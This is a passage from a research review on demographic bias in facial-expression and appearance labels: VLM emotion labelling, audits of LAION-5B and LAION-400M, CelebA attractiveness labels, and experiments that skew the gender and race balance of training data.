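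The prompt can also ruin the labels. The original benchmark's main prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected fewer had to make up the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.43 with one that set no fixed number.

To turn probabilities into ratings, Hallmen and colleagues needed expert ratings of similar images, which most developers don't have. Without that step, only two models were significantly better than a second expert. The average of three experts is a tougher standard than one expert, and only one model significantly beat it.

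The method helped much less on photographs of real people. On 2,052 pictures of people posing six expressions, it raised accuracy by three percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the neutral faces and the "neutral" option, the method lowered accuracy by about two points.

### When the same expression gets different labels

To find out whether a VLM labels the same expression differently on different people, researchers have to hold the expression constant and compare groups.

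#### Women's and men's smiles

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, did this with action units, a standard way of coding facial muscle movements. Happiness combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled up. Chen and Joo used software to find faces showing both movements, then counted how many carried the label "happy":

| Collection | Men labelled "happy" | Women labelled "happy" |
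|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, human labels | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| AffectNet, machine labels | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| ExpW (web images) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web images) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% |

The gaps are statistically significant in the web collections but not in the laboratory collections. A classifier trained on the human labels produced the machine labels. Its gap between men and women was small for full smiles but larger for faces with neither movement, where it labelled 15.1% of men and 23.6% of women "happy". Chen and Joo also found that annotators of web images labelled men "angry" more often than women with the same muscle movements, and tended to label younger people "happy" more often than older people. They found no consistent effect of race, but most of the people in their data were white.

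Chen and Joo conclude that annotators judge women's and men's smiles differently, but errors in the muscle-detection software could produce some of the same gap. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men in a collection are really smiling, and the software detects 85% of smiles and wrongly detects one on 10% of unsmiling faces. Among the faces it classifies as smiling, 93% of the women and 85% of the men are really smiling. Unbiased annotators who labelled all the really smiling faces "happy", and no others, would then show a gap of eight points.

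The software was about equally accurate for women and men in 24,600 expert-coded images, with about 89% accuracy for lip corners. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because the example works even if the software's error rates are the same for both. The explanation fits RAF-DB less well, because women and men in that dataset were labelled "happy" equally often when the software found neither movement. Chen and Joo also cite psychological research in which observers saw women as happier than men when their smiles were equally intense. Some bias among annotators is therefore likely, but it may be smaller than the table suggests.

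*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) also found men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that image generators produce more male-looking faces when asked for anger or disgust. A developer who tests a VLM on generated faces should therefore check that gender and emotion are unrelated in the test set.

#### One synthetic face, many versions

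Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces in which gender, race, age, smiling, lighting and head position vary independently. This avoided the problem of comparing different people's smiles. Human raters had confirmed that the changes worked about equally well across groups. For each face, they measured how much closer CLIP placed it to a text such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to a neutral text.

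Smiling shifted these scores more than age did. As the smile widened, the scores for warmth and competence rose most steeply for Black women, whose faces had the lowest competence scores of any group when smiling least and the highest when smiling most. When the researchers repeated their analysis of age on ordinary photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely, the distinctive pattern for Black women was no longer clear.

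This is good evidence that one version of CLIP treats the same change in expression differently depending on who is shown. But the study measured associations with traits, not emotion labels. It also varied age for only one expression, so it can't show whether CLIP treats the same smile differently on a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

CLIP's similarity scores may be a weak basis for emotion labels. In *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics*, Roygaga and Bharati tested whether six CLIP-style models could pick the happier of two faces. With a standard text prompt, the models agreed with human ratings on 49% to 59% of pairs from the Chicago Face Database, where chance is 50%. Agreement was higher on two other collections, at 54% to 76%.

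#### Posed emotions by race

Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues (2024), in *From Bias to Balance*, tested VLMs on photographs of people posing set expressions. These are the shares GPT-4o recognised:

| Posed expression | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 93.7% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Happy | 88.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Disgust | 72.4% | 89.4% | 97.4% | 85.0% |
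| Surprise | 75.0% | 83.0% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Anger | 57.8% | 77.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Sad | 46.6% | 36.7% | 56.4% | 43.9% |
| Fear | 16.3% | 57.5% | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's recognition rates for fear followed the same order, from 36.7% for Asian faces to 63.1% for Black faces. In a collection of 100 frightened Asian people and 100 frightened Black people, GPT-4o would label about 16 of the Asian people and 58 of the Black people as afraid. An analyst using those labels could wrongly conclude that fear was much less common among the Asian people.

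The percentages fit a sample of 49 Asian faces posing fear. If the faces are independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 16.3% is about 9% to 29%, still far below the rate for Black faces. The cause of the gap is less certain, because different people posed for the photographs and may have posed fear differently. A classifier that Chhua and colleagues trained on CLIP embeddings recognised fear in 91.8% of the same Asian faces, so the expressions were probably distinguishable, though the classifier may have seen other photographs of the same people during training.

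Overall accuracy by race is misleading in this study because all the Asian and Hispanic faces from one of the three collections were neutral, the easiest expression to label, which raises the averages for those groups.

*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) also found a racial gap, using a test that involves choosing a word for someone's mental state from a picture of their eyes. GPT-4o outperformed people on upright images, but did better with White faces than with non-White ones. The human participants showed no significant difference. So a model that outperforms the average person doesn't necessarily treat groups more equally than people do. These results all come from 2024 models, and current models may have different gaps.

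### What three coarse classes hide

Coarse classes like PicPersona-TOD's "positive", "neutral" and "negative" make a labelling model look more accurate, because confusing anger with disgust no longer counts as an error. They also remove information that a downstream system may need.

Suppose a collection has 100 unhappy women, of whom 80 look sad and 20 angry, and 100 unhappy men, of whom 80 look angry and 20 sad. With three classes, all 200 faces are labelled "negative", so an auditor would find no stereotypical bias. A customer service system trained on the labels would also learn to respond to sadness and anger in the same way, although a sad customer may want sympathy and an angry one a refund.

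Tsangko and colleagues' results suggest how much information is lost when emotion labels are reduced to three classes. GPT-4o gave each face an emotion label and scored how positive and how intense the expression was. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover the labels from the two scores alone. Its F1 scores were 0.96 for "neutral" and 0.93 for "happiness", but only 0.44 for "anger" and 0.00 for "disgust". Three classes contain even less information than the positivity and intensity scores.

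Surprise does not fit clearly into the positive, negative or neutral class, since people look surprised at both birthday parties and car accidents. If a VLM often labels fear as "surprise" and the developer counts surprise as neutral, many frightened people will be missing from the negative class. If the VLM makes this mistake more often for one group, that group will look calmer in the dataset than it was.

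### Formality of dress

None of these emotion studies tested formality labels. Lu and Zhong's good result on neckties is only indirect evidence about such labels, because a model can detect a tie without being able to classify which clothes suit which occasions. A high score on ties also doesn't show whose dress code the model's formality labels would follow.

A VLM that relies on ties to judge formality could introduce a gender skew. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are dressed formally by local standards, and 70 of the men but none of the women wear ties. If the VLM labels every outfit with a tie "formal", but only half of the others, it would label 85 men and 50 women as formally dressed. Men would appear to dress more formally in the resulting dataset, even though everyone was formally dressed.

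Culture causes a different problem because it can change the reference label. A sari may be everyday clothing for one woman and wedding clothing for another. Many people wear a headscarf or turban for religious reasons at work, at home and at parties, so the garment alone is weak evidence of the occasion. If a VLM labels such clothing "casual" because it differs from a Western suit, or "formal" because it looks ceremonial, it will skew the formality labels of a whole religious group. We can't tell from Lu and Zhong's figures whether VLMs do this.

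Formality is even harder to judge in PicPersona-TOD because its photographs are close crops of faces, which often showed GPT-4o little more than a collar, a neckline, hair and make-up. Without reference labels from people who know the local dress codes, we can't tell how many of the users it labelled "casual" had dressed up.

To test formality labels directly, researchers could ask viewers from several countries to rate the formality of the same outfits, and first measure how often the viewers agree with each other. They could then keep each outfit fixed and change the wearer's apparent gender, age or race. If the VLM's label changed while the viewers' ratings stayed the same, the label would depend on the wearer as well as the clothes.

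Tests on written language can't replace tests on images. A model that can tell a formal letter from a casual message by vocabulary and grammar may not recognise formal clothes. The same applies to emotion. Zhu and Gligorić's best method for *Friends* used only the transcripts, so its score doesn't measure how well a VLM would label the actors' faces in a photograph.

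## Audits of web-scale image collections and the models trained on them

Many image generators and vision-language models learn from images and captions scraped from the web. Auditors use machine labels to find out who appears in them. Recent audits found more men than women, and more angry men and happy women than we would expect if gender and expression were unrelated. The gender imbalances partly predict how models trained on such data behave, although this doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour.

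### Who appears in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit, publishes lists of links to web images with their alt text, the description a web page attaches to an image. Its largest collection, LAION-5B, has billions of entries. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, researchers sampled just over a million links from the collection's two main parts, one English and one multilingual. Only 464,161 of the images could still be downloaded. In these they found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels, which they labelled with specialised classifiers, not VLMs.

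FairFace, a classifier that shares its name with the face dataset, labelled 57% to 61% of the sampled faces as men, depending on the part of LAION-5B. The open-source package DeepFace labelled over 70% of the same faces as men. The sampling margin of error is at most about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap.

The tools' published error rates also can't explain why FairFace labelled 60% of the faces as men and DeepFace labelled 70%. FairFace's reported accuracy on gender is 94% and DeepFace's is 97.4%, each on a different benchmark. If each tool made errors equally often on women and men, the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise these shares only to about 61% and 71%. At least one tool must therefore have done worse on these web faces than on its benchmark, or made most of its errors on one gender. For example, DeepFace would report 70% men in a collection that was really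 60% men if it labelled every man correctly and a quarter of the women as men.

The tools also differed on the details of age and race. People aged 20 to 39 dominated in both sets of results, but FairFace placed more of them in their twenties and DeepFace more in their thirties. Both tools labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White, but FairFace labelled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did. The paper compares these racial shares with an even split between six groups, about 16% each, which doesn't match the make-up of any real population.

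More than half of the sampled links failed, which adds further uncertainty because the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that the missing images showed a different mix of people. If small personal sites disappear faster than news sites and shops, for instance, the audit would underrepresent the people pictured on personal sites.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly everyone in LAION-400M, an older collection of 400 million image-text pairs. A detector first drew boxes around people. Human checkers reviewed 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5%. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% missed someone. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

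Three small VLMs (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) answered a multiple-choice question about gender for a sample of three million boxes. The prompt told them to answer only if they were sure and included an "unclear" option. The researchers shuffled the options so that a model that tended to choose "A" would not favour one gender. All three models gave the same answer for 73% of the boxes.

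The classifier trained on these answers matched them on 97.2% of test images. That figure is inflated because the three VLMs had agreed on nearly all of the test images. The classifier also had to label images like the 27% on which the VLMs disagreed, which are presumably harder, and the test barely measured its performance on those. On two datasets with human gender labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

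The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes male, 35% female, and the rest "mixed" or "unclear". Men make up about 55% of the boxes labelled male or female, less than either tool's figure for LAION-5B. The two audits could both be right, since they covered different collections and one counted whole bodies while the other counted only faces. Girrbach and colleagues used the same classifiers on CC12M, another web collection, and found a similar composition.

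#### Race labels

For race, the researchers began with images whose captions contained a related keyword, such as a country name. They kept a person as a training example only if all three VLMs gave the label that the keyword suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the "Black" sample but only 2.7% of the "Latino" sample.

Part of that difference must come from the captions, since a photograph captioned "Brazil" may show a German tourist. But the selection also means that the classifier learned the category "Latino" from people whom three VLMs all labelled Latino, so it may miss Latino people who look different from them. Some of the apparent scarcity of Latino people in LAION-400M could therefore come from the labels, even though the classifier correctly identified 91% of the Latino people in its own test set.

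More than half of the boxes were labelled "unclear" for race. About 28% were labelled "White", roughly four times as many as "Black", the next largest group. Excluding the unclear boxes, at least 56% were labelled White, which is consistent with the 50% to 60% that FairFace and DeepFace found in LAION-5B. FairFace and DeepFace assigned a race to every face, whereas this classifier could choose "unclear". A later section considers that option as a remedy.

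The abstentions may have skewed the shares of the other labels. In the test images, the classifier mislabelled White people as "unclear" more often than other people, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is even higher. They also saw signs that the classifier may label additional Black people "unclear". Without reference labels for a random sample of the unclear boxes, we can't tell the net effect of these errors on the shares.

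#### The human check

Two people labelled 648 of the images, which the researchers had chosen to cover every predicted gender and race. On race, the classifier agreed with the human labellers almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its average agreement with a human was 0.638, compared with 0.654 between the two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is a good result for labels of perceived race, but the totals could still be wrong if most of the classifier's errors go in one direction.

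The gender labels matched human labels more closely. The classifier never labelled someone male whom the humans had labelled female, or the reverse. Most differences involved people the humans had labelled "unclear" or "mixed". When most of the body was hidden, the classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If a picture shows only a suited arm, the audit may count a man where a human would count nobody, so the 42% and 35% figures partly reflect clothing.

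### Which faces look angry or happy

To find out whether an emotion is linked to a group, *Unmasking LAION-5B* uses a measure called Ducher's Z. For men and anger, when angry men are more common than expected, the formula is:

Z = (p(male and angry) − p(male) × p(angry)) / (smaller of p(male) and p(angry) − p(male) × p(angry))

p is a share of all faces. The numerator is the share of angry men above what we would expect if gender and anger were unrelated. The denominator is the largest excess possible given the overall shares of men and angry faces. Z is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the overlap is as large as it can be. When the overlap is smaller than expected, a similar formula divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall, giving a Z between 0 and −1.

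The reported Z for men and anger is 0.42. For example, if 60% of 10,000 faces were male and 5% were angry, 300 of the 500 angry faces would be male if gender and anger were unrelated. At most, all 500 could be male, an excess of 200. A Z of 0.42 means 42% of that excess, or 84 more angry men, so 384 of the 500 angry faces, or about 77%, would be male.

For women and happiness, Z is 0.19. If women make up 40% of all faces and fewer than 40% of faces are happy, about 51% of happy faces are women's. Both associations are clear, but the one for anger is stronger.

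The 95% confidence interval for men and anger runs only from 0.40 to 0.43. The researchers calculated it by resampling the labelled faces 1,000 times, so it accounts for sampling error but not for labelling errors. Their expression classifier, Emo-AffectNet, matches the reference label on 66.4% of images in AffectNet, so many labels could be wrong, and the errors may differ between women and men.

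Even small differences in false-alarm rates could produce this result. Suppose that 4% of the women and 4% of the men are really angry, and that the classifier detects 60% of the angry faces in both groups. If it also labels as angry 1% of the women and 5.2% of the men who are not, men's faces will make up about 77% of those it labels angry.

The paper reports the association with both FairFace and DeepFace. That rules out an oddity in one tool's gender labels, but both results use the same emotion labels. Chen and Joo found that annotators of web images labelled men "angry" more often than women with the same muscle movements. A classifier trained on such labels could repeat the pattern here. The men in LAION-5B may well look angrier on average, but separating that from the classifier's errors would require human labels, preferably from people who can't see who the face belongs to.

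On the same measure, women in their twenties have a Z of 0.35 by FairFace's labels. With 40% women overall, about 61% of people in their twenties would be women, if that age group makes up less than 40% of the faces. Men are over-represented from age 30 upwards by FairFace's labels and from 40 upwards by DeepFace's. A model using these images would therefore be trained on many young women and older men, but relatively few older women. Middle Eastern women have a Z of −0.32, which would mean that only about 27% of Middle Eastern faces are women's.

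### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues collected every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "suspect". They compared each group's share of the people in those images with its share in the whole collection. The table shows the changes.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
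| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase means the share is about three times as large as in the rest of the data. If Middle Eastern people made up 2% of the people in the collection, they would make up about 6% of those in images captioned with crime words.

The captions don't establish that the person pictured committed a crime, since that person might be a victim, a police officer or an actor. The word list also includes "battery", which appears in phone advertisements as well as in reports of assaults. Such mismatches make the numbers a poor measure of how often people are accused of crimes on the web. They matter less for predicting what a model could learn, because a model like CLIP learns from paired images and text whatever the reason they were paired.

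The tone of the captions also differs between groups. Girrbach and colleagues scored the captions with software that counts positive and negative words, then excluded neutral captions. Of the rest, 21% were negative for images of women, 33% for images of men and 40% for images of Middle Eastern people. A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the difference between women and men.

A dataset can have both more positive and more hateful captions for women. Software for detecting hate speech gave higher scores to captions for images of women, and many of the highest scores went to captions of sexual content. The software focuses on hate speech against women and immigrants, which may explain part of the difference.

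The researchers also had a VLM, InternVL3-8B, write a new description of each person, with instructions to be objective and avoid emotional language. Crime words appeared in only 0.1% to 0.3% of these descriptions, but almost three times as often for men as for women. The pictures could show more male prisoners, for example, or the VLM could interpret men's pictures differently, and Girrbach and colleagues say that these explanations are hard to separate. The result suggests that replacing web captions with VLM descriptions will make crime words rare but not evenly distributed between men and women.

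### A favourable label with different conditions

A measure such as Ducher's Z can show that women receive a label more often than men, but not whether the label is applied to both by the same standards. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, examined whether those standards differ in CelebA's 202,599 celebrity photographs. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "attractive", which reflects the taste of the human annotators.

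Park and He grouped the other 39 labels into seven bundles by how often they occur together. One bundle has 16 labels, including "young", "heavy makeup", "wearing lipstick" and "smiling". Another has 14, including "grey hair", "double chin", "moustache", "wearing necktie" and "male". They assigned each photograph to the bundle for which it had the highest proportion of labels. For example, a picture with eight of the 16 youthful labels and two of the 14 older, masculine ones would go into the youthful bundle.

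| Bundle | Women labelled "attractive" | Men labelled "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Youthful, with make-up | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Older and masculine | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Women received the favourable label more often than men in six of the seven bundles. The exception was the older, masculine bundle, where the share of women given the label was lower than the share of men, and far lower than the share of women in the youthful bundle. Overall rates alone would suggest that CelebA favours women, and would hide how much the label depends on looking young and wearing make-up.

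The 5.9% figure is the weakest part of this evidence. Few women are in the older, masculine bundle, partly because "male" is one of its labels. When Park and He removed "male" from the grouping, the corresponding bundle still had only 255 women among 21,030 photographs. The pattern persisted, but women with labels such as "moustache" are an unusual sample, and some of them may be mislabelled men. The comparison also can't separate the effect of age from that of facial hair or weight. The result is consistent with a double standard of ageing, but it doesn't prove that annotators would judge an older woman and an otherwise similar man differently.

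Models trained on CelebA's labels showed related patterns. When separate models predicted "attractive" from the other labels for women and men, "chubby" lowered the prediction for women but had little effect or raised it slightly for men. Another model, trained on all the photographs with "male" as an input, predicted "attractive" correctly 79% of the time, but that score doesn't measure whether the annotators' standards were fair.

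### How well the data predict a model's gender bias

CelebA is small enough that researchers can train a model on it and inspect that model. To study models trained on web-scale data, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words in LAION-400M and compared the gender balance of the people in the associated images with how strongly existing models associate the same words with each gender.

They used words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found all the captions that contain it and kept those whose images show only women or only men. The female ratio is then:

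female ratio = images showing only women / (images showing only women + images showing only men)

If "sailor" appears with 200 images of women and 800 of men, its female ratio is 20%. The researchers kept only words that appear at least 100 times, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another.

For CLIP, they measured bias by comparing how close each word is to pictures of women and of men:

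CLIP bias = (average similarity to women's images − average similarity to men's images) / standard deviation of the similarities across all the images

Suppose the word "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the images of women and 0.22 to the images of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its bias is (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.02 = 1, so CLIP places "nurse" one standard deviation closer to the images of women. A negative value would mean that the word is closer to the images of men.

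Words that appeared more often with women in the data also tended to be more closely associated with women in CLIP. The researchers measured this relationship with R², the share of the variation in the models' bias that a straight-line fit explains. On the longer word list, R² was 0.71 with test images from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other image sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, although it was weaker for the shorter list, which has more general words and adjectives.

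The team then tested two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" and "a picture of a client", generated about 100 usable images per word, and calculated the share that showed women. LAION-400M's female ratios predicted these shares with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

#### What an R² of 0.6 to 0.7 means

Girrbach and colleagues describe the result as predicting 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. R² measures how well the data predict which words have more bias than others, not how much bias balanced data would remove. If a generator produced exactly 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every word, R² would be 1, even though the generator would be adding a large bias of its own.

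In Stable Diffusion, many words that appear mostly with women in LAION-400M still produced mostly men. Fitting more flexible curves raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so using a straight line is not the main reason the prediction is imperfect. The researchers suspect that a word can also pick up an association with women or men indirectly, from other words that often appear next to it, even if it rarely appears with either itself.

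The prediction is also weaker for some of the words that matter most. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned towards men in both LAION-400M and CLIP. But the strength of a word's gender association in the data poorly predicted its strength in the model, both among the crime words and among 42 words for personality traits. An auditor could use the data to predict that CLIP links crime words to men, but not to predict reliably which of them it links most strongly.

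For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't White. The collection's lack of diversity therefore makes it harder to study. We can't assume that racial bias passes from data to models in the same way as gender bias.

#### Whether the data caused the bias

Words are associated with genders in similar ways across much of the web, so statistics from one collection may predict the behaviour of a model trained on another. For example, the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet the ratios from LAION-400M predicted their output about as well as they predicted CLIP's bias. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a model learned its bias from the particular images the researchers counted.

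The Stable Diffusion test has a second problem. InternVL3-2B labelled the generated images, and it was also one of the three VLMs whose answers trained the classifier for LAION-400M. Suppose that women make up 40% of the executives in the data and 30% of the generated ones, and that both sets of labels count one in five of these women as men because they wear suits. The recorded shares would fall to 32% and 24%. Both shares for "dancer" would stay nearly correct, because few dancers wear suits. Such errors shift the recorded shares for the data and the model's output in the same direction for the same words, which makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

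The effect is probably modest. The classifier learned mainly from images on which two other VLMs agreed with InternVL3-2B, so errors peculiar to that model would mostly be excluded. The human check also found no confusion between men and women in LAION-400M. The CLIP result doesn't depend on using InternVL3-2B to label both the training data and the test images, since the link was still strong on test pictures with human gender labels and on synthetic faces. A human check of the generated images would show how much the shared labeller matters for Stable Diffusion.

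These results make it likely that models learn much of their gender bias from their data, since CLIP is trained to match such images and captions. To measure how much, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as in the experiments in the next section.

### Whether a larger collection helps

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger image collection dilutes the stereotypes in a smaller one. They compared CLIP models trained on either 400 million or two billion image-text pairs from LAION, using photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database who had self-reported their race and gender. Everyone had a neutral expression and wore the same grey T-shirt, so clothing and mood could not influence the result.

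The models had to divide their probability among eight labels: "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". In the larger models, increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but in the smaller models it lowered the probability by 20% and 47%.

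The finding for larger models comes from a single design, ViT-L-14, so it may not apply to large models in general. The scoring method also magnifies small differences, because it multiplies each similarity by 100 before converting it into a probability. A difference of 0.01 in similarity therefore makes one label 2.7 times as probable as another. The models also had few harmless labels to choose from, because most of the labels on the list were insults. The test shows that these models associated some groups with crime more than others, but it doesn't measure how often they would call someone a criminal in ordinary use.

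A larger collection also contains different material, so size may not be the cause. Girrbach and colleagues describe a study by Al Sahili and colleagues that compared two CLIP models of equal size, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias, and the one trained on OpenAI's private data had more racial bias. Since the datasets were the same size, their content is a likely reason for the difference, though the training procedures may also have differed. All of these models are older, so the results are more useful as a warning against relying on dataset size than as a description of current systems.

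### How emotion words change who appears in generated faces

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested whether asking an image generator for an emotion changes the person depicted as well as the expression, as would be expected if the generator had learned to associate anger with older men. The study covered eight generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers asked each for "a photorealistic portrait" of a person, either with no emotion or with one of six, and kept 1,000 faces per prompt from each generator. They then used FairFace to label all 56,000 faces.

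Faces were much older when the prompt asked for an angry person. The share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% without an emotion word to 53.8%, while the share aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%. Disgust had its most striking effect on race, raising the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cutting the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%.

Words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness all raised the share of men. Across the eight models, about 58% of faces were male when the prompt had no emotion word, compared with 73.9% for sadness and 73.3% for fear. The generators seem to associate negative emotions in general with men, which isn't a simple copy of human stereotypes, since those tend to link sadness and fear with women.

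FairFace's errors are unlikely to explain a shift of more than 40 percentage points. An angry expression can deepen wrinkles, which could lead FairFace to classify young people as older, so the researchers tested it by generating faces with a stated age, gender and race for every emotion. FairFace recovered the stated gender at least 97% of the time, and its rates of confusion between young, middle-aged and old faces were low and similar across emotions.

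The models behind these averages differed widely. When the prompt contained no emotion word, the share of women ranged from 3.0% in one generator to 95.1% in another. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46.2% women from English prompts and 0.3% from Chinese ones, although the Chinese wording didn't specify a gender.

Separate totals for age, gender and race can also hide missing groups. Of 1,000 faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 97.4% were under 40, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If these attributes were unrelated, about 23 of the faces would show young Black women, but only six did.

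The LAION audits partly explain the effect of emotion words. Men were over-represented among the angry and disgusted faces in LAION-5B, and people under 30 were under-represented, which matches the direction of the shifts for gender and age. But the links between emotion and age in LAION-5B were weak, and those between emotion and race were slight, depended on the tool, and don't account for a jump in White faces from 49.0% to 81.4%.

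The generators may have exaggerated small associations in their data. They may also have learned from captions that contain the word "angry", and the people in those images could differ from the people whose faces a classifier labels as angry. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* cites both LAION audits as a possible explanation but says the cause is not established. Most of the developers haven't disclosed enough about their training data for anyone to check.

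Whatever the cause, the effect matters to developers who use generated faces to balance a dataset by emotion. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 faces with no emotion word in the prompt and 1,000 angry ones. At the average rates, the first set would have about 75 people aged 40 to 59 and the second about 538. The emotions would be balanced overall, but 88% of the middle-aged people would be angry, compared with about a third of those aged 20 to 39. A classifier trained on these faces could learn to treat signs of age as signs of anger. Specifying age, gender and race in every prompt would avoid much of this, since the faces the researchers generated that way mostly matched the request.

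## Experiments that vary the training data

To test whether skewed data make a model unfair, researchers build several versions of one dataset that differ only in which demographic groups appear with which labels. They train the same model on each version and compare its errors by group. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation like the one Girrbach and colleagues found between bias in LAION-400M and bias in CLIP. In experiments on facial expressions, models were worse at recognising an emotion in women when women were missing only from the training images for that emotion than when they were missing from the whole dataset.

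### Removing all the women, or only the angry ones

*Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) used AffectNet, a collection of web photographs sorted by facial expression. Women make up about half of its 282,853 training images, but 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones, according to gender labels from the FairFace classifier. The researchers discarded images until each of seven classes (six emotions and "neutral") had as many women as men. They then drew training sets of about 117,000 images from those that remained.

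In some sets, they changed the share of women in every class at once, from none to all. In others, they changed it in one class and kept the rest evenly split. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on each of the 88 sets, repeated the whole process three times, and tested the models on AffectNet's test images. The table shows the most extreme sets.

| Training set | Hit rate for women minus hit rate for men |
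|---|---|
| No women at all | −6 points on average, −24 for anger |
| No men at all | +7 points on average |
| No women among the angry faces | −44 points for anger |
| No men among the angry faces | +47 points for anger |
| No women among the neutral faces | −69 points for "neutral" |
| No men among the neutral faces | +76 points for "neutral" |

The authors conclude that representational bias has "a weaker impact than expected" and that stereotypical bias has a much stronger impact. The averages support this, but the 24-point gap for anger is large. Removing all the men had no comparable effect on how well the models recognised men's anger. The authors suggest that women and men may express emotions differently, but they didn't test this.

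The most informative comparison is between the two sets without angry women. Each has 6,962 angry faces, all labelled male. The first set has no women in the other six classes either, while the second has 55,204. Including these women nearly doubled the gap in recognising anger, from 24 points to 44.

Leaving women out entirely may do more harm than was measured here. FairFace's reported accuracy on gender is 92% to 98%, so a set of 117,375 "men" could contain roughly 2,300 to 9,400 women. The network had also been trained on ImageNet, a general image collection, before it was trained on AffectNet. Neither problem explains why the gap for anger grew from 24 points to 44, since both sets have the same kind of angry faces and both models started from the same network.

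Few real datasets are this skewed. In AffectNet as collected, 28% of the angry faces are women's. If the gap grew linearly from zero at an even split to 44 points with no women, it would be about 19 points at 28%. The actual gap may be smaller, because the effect tended to grow faster near the extremes.

It is also unclear whether a small skew is harmless. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Gender stereotyping impact in facial expression recognition*, used a training set of 9,475 images and reported a "safety range" of stereotypical bias that didn't seem to affect the model. The 2024 study used 117,375 images and found no such range. A larger dataset may let a model learn weaker patterns, or the smaller experiment may have been too noisy to detect them.

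### How gender becomes a cue for emotion

A classifier learns to use whatever helps it predict the training labels. If women are equally rare in every emotion category, a face's gender doesn't help predict its emotion, and the model can learn what anger looks like from men and apply it to women. If women are missing only from the angry faces, the model can avoid mistakes in training by never labelling a woman "angry".

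AffectNet's counts show how this could affect an ambiguous face. The training data contain 6,962 angry women and 11,175 sad women, so 38% of the women in these two classes are angry. For men, the counts are 17,803 and 14,156, so 56% are angry. Suppose a woman and a man have the same expression, which fits anger and sadness equally well. A model that can recognise gender and picks the more likely label will call the woman sad and the man angry. Deleting nine tenths of the women from each class wouldn't change this, because 38% of the remaining women would still be angry.

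Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they skewed the angry class, the hit rate for anger fell by up to 40 points in the group they removed but rose by less than 10 in the other group. The models also became slightly better at recognising the removed group's other emotions, presumably because they no longer misclassified those emotions as anger. Skewing the two largest classes, "happy" and "neutral", shifted the gaps for other emotions by up to 20 points.

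PicPersona-TOD's effect on a trained model therefore probably depends more on its unpublished figures for emotion by gender than on its overall totals.

### Adding race and more measures of bias

*Biased Heritage*, by some of the same researchers, extended the experiment to race and to skew in two emotions at once. The team varied the share of women, or of White people, in every class, only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. They trained 198 models and applied seven measures of model bias.

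On most of these measures, skewing anger and sadness together produced more bias than skewing happiness alone. Yet Cramér's V, a common measure of stereotypical bias in a dataset, ranks the happy-only sets as more biased. Its formula is:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

χ² adds up (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over every combination of group and emotion, where the expected count is what we would see if the two were unrelated. n is the number of images, and m is the number of groups or emotions, whichever is smaller, minus one. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible.

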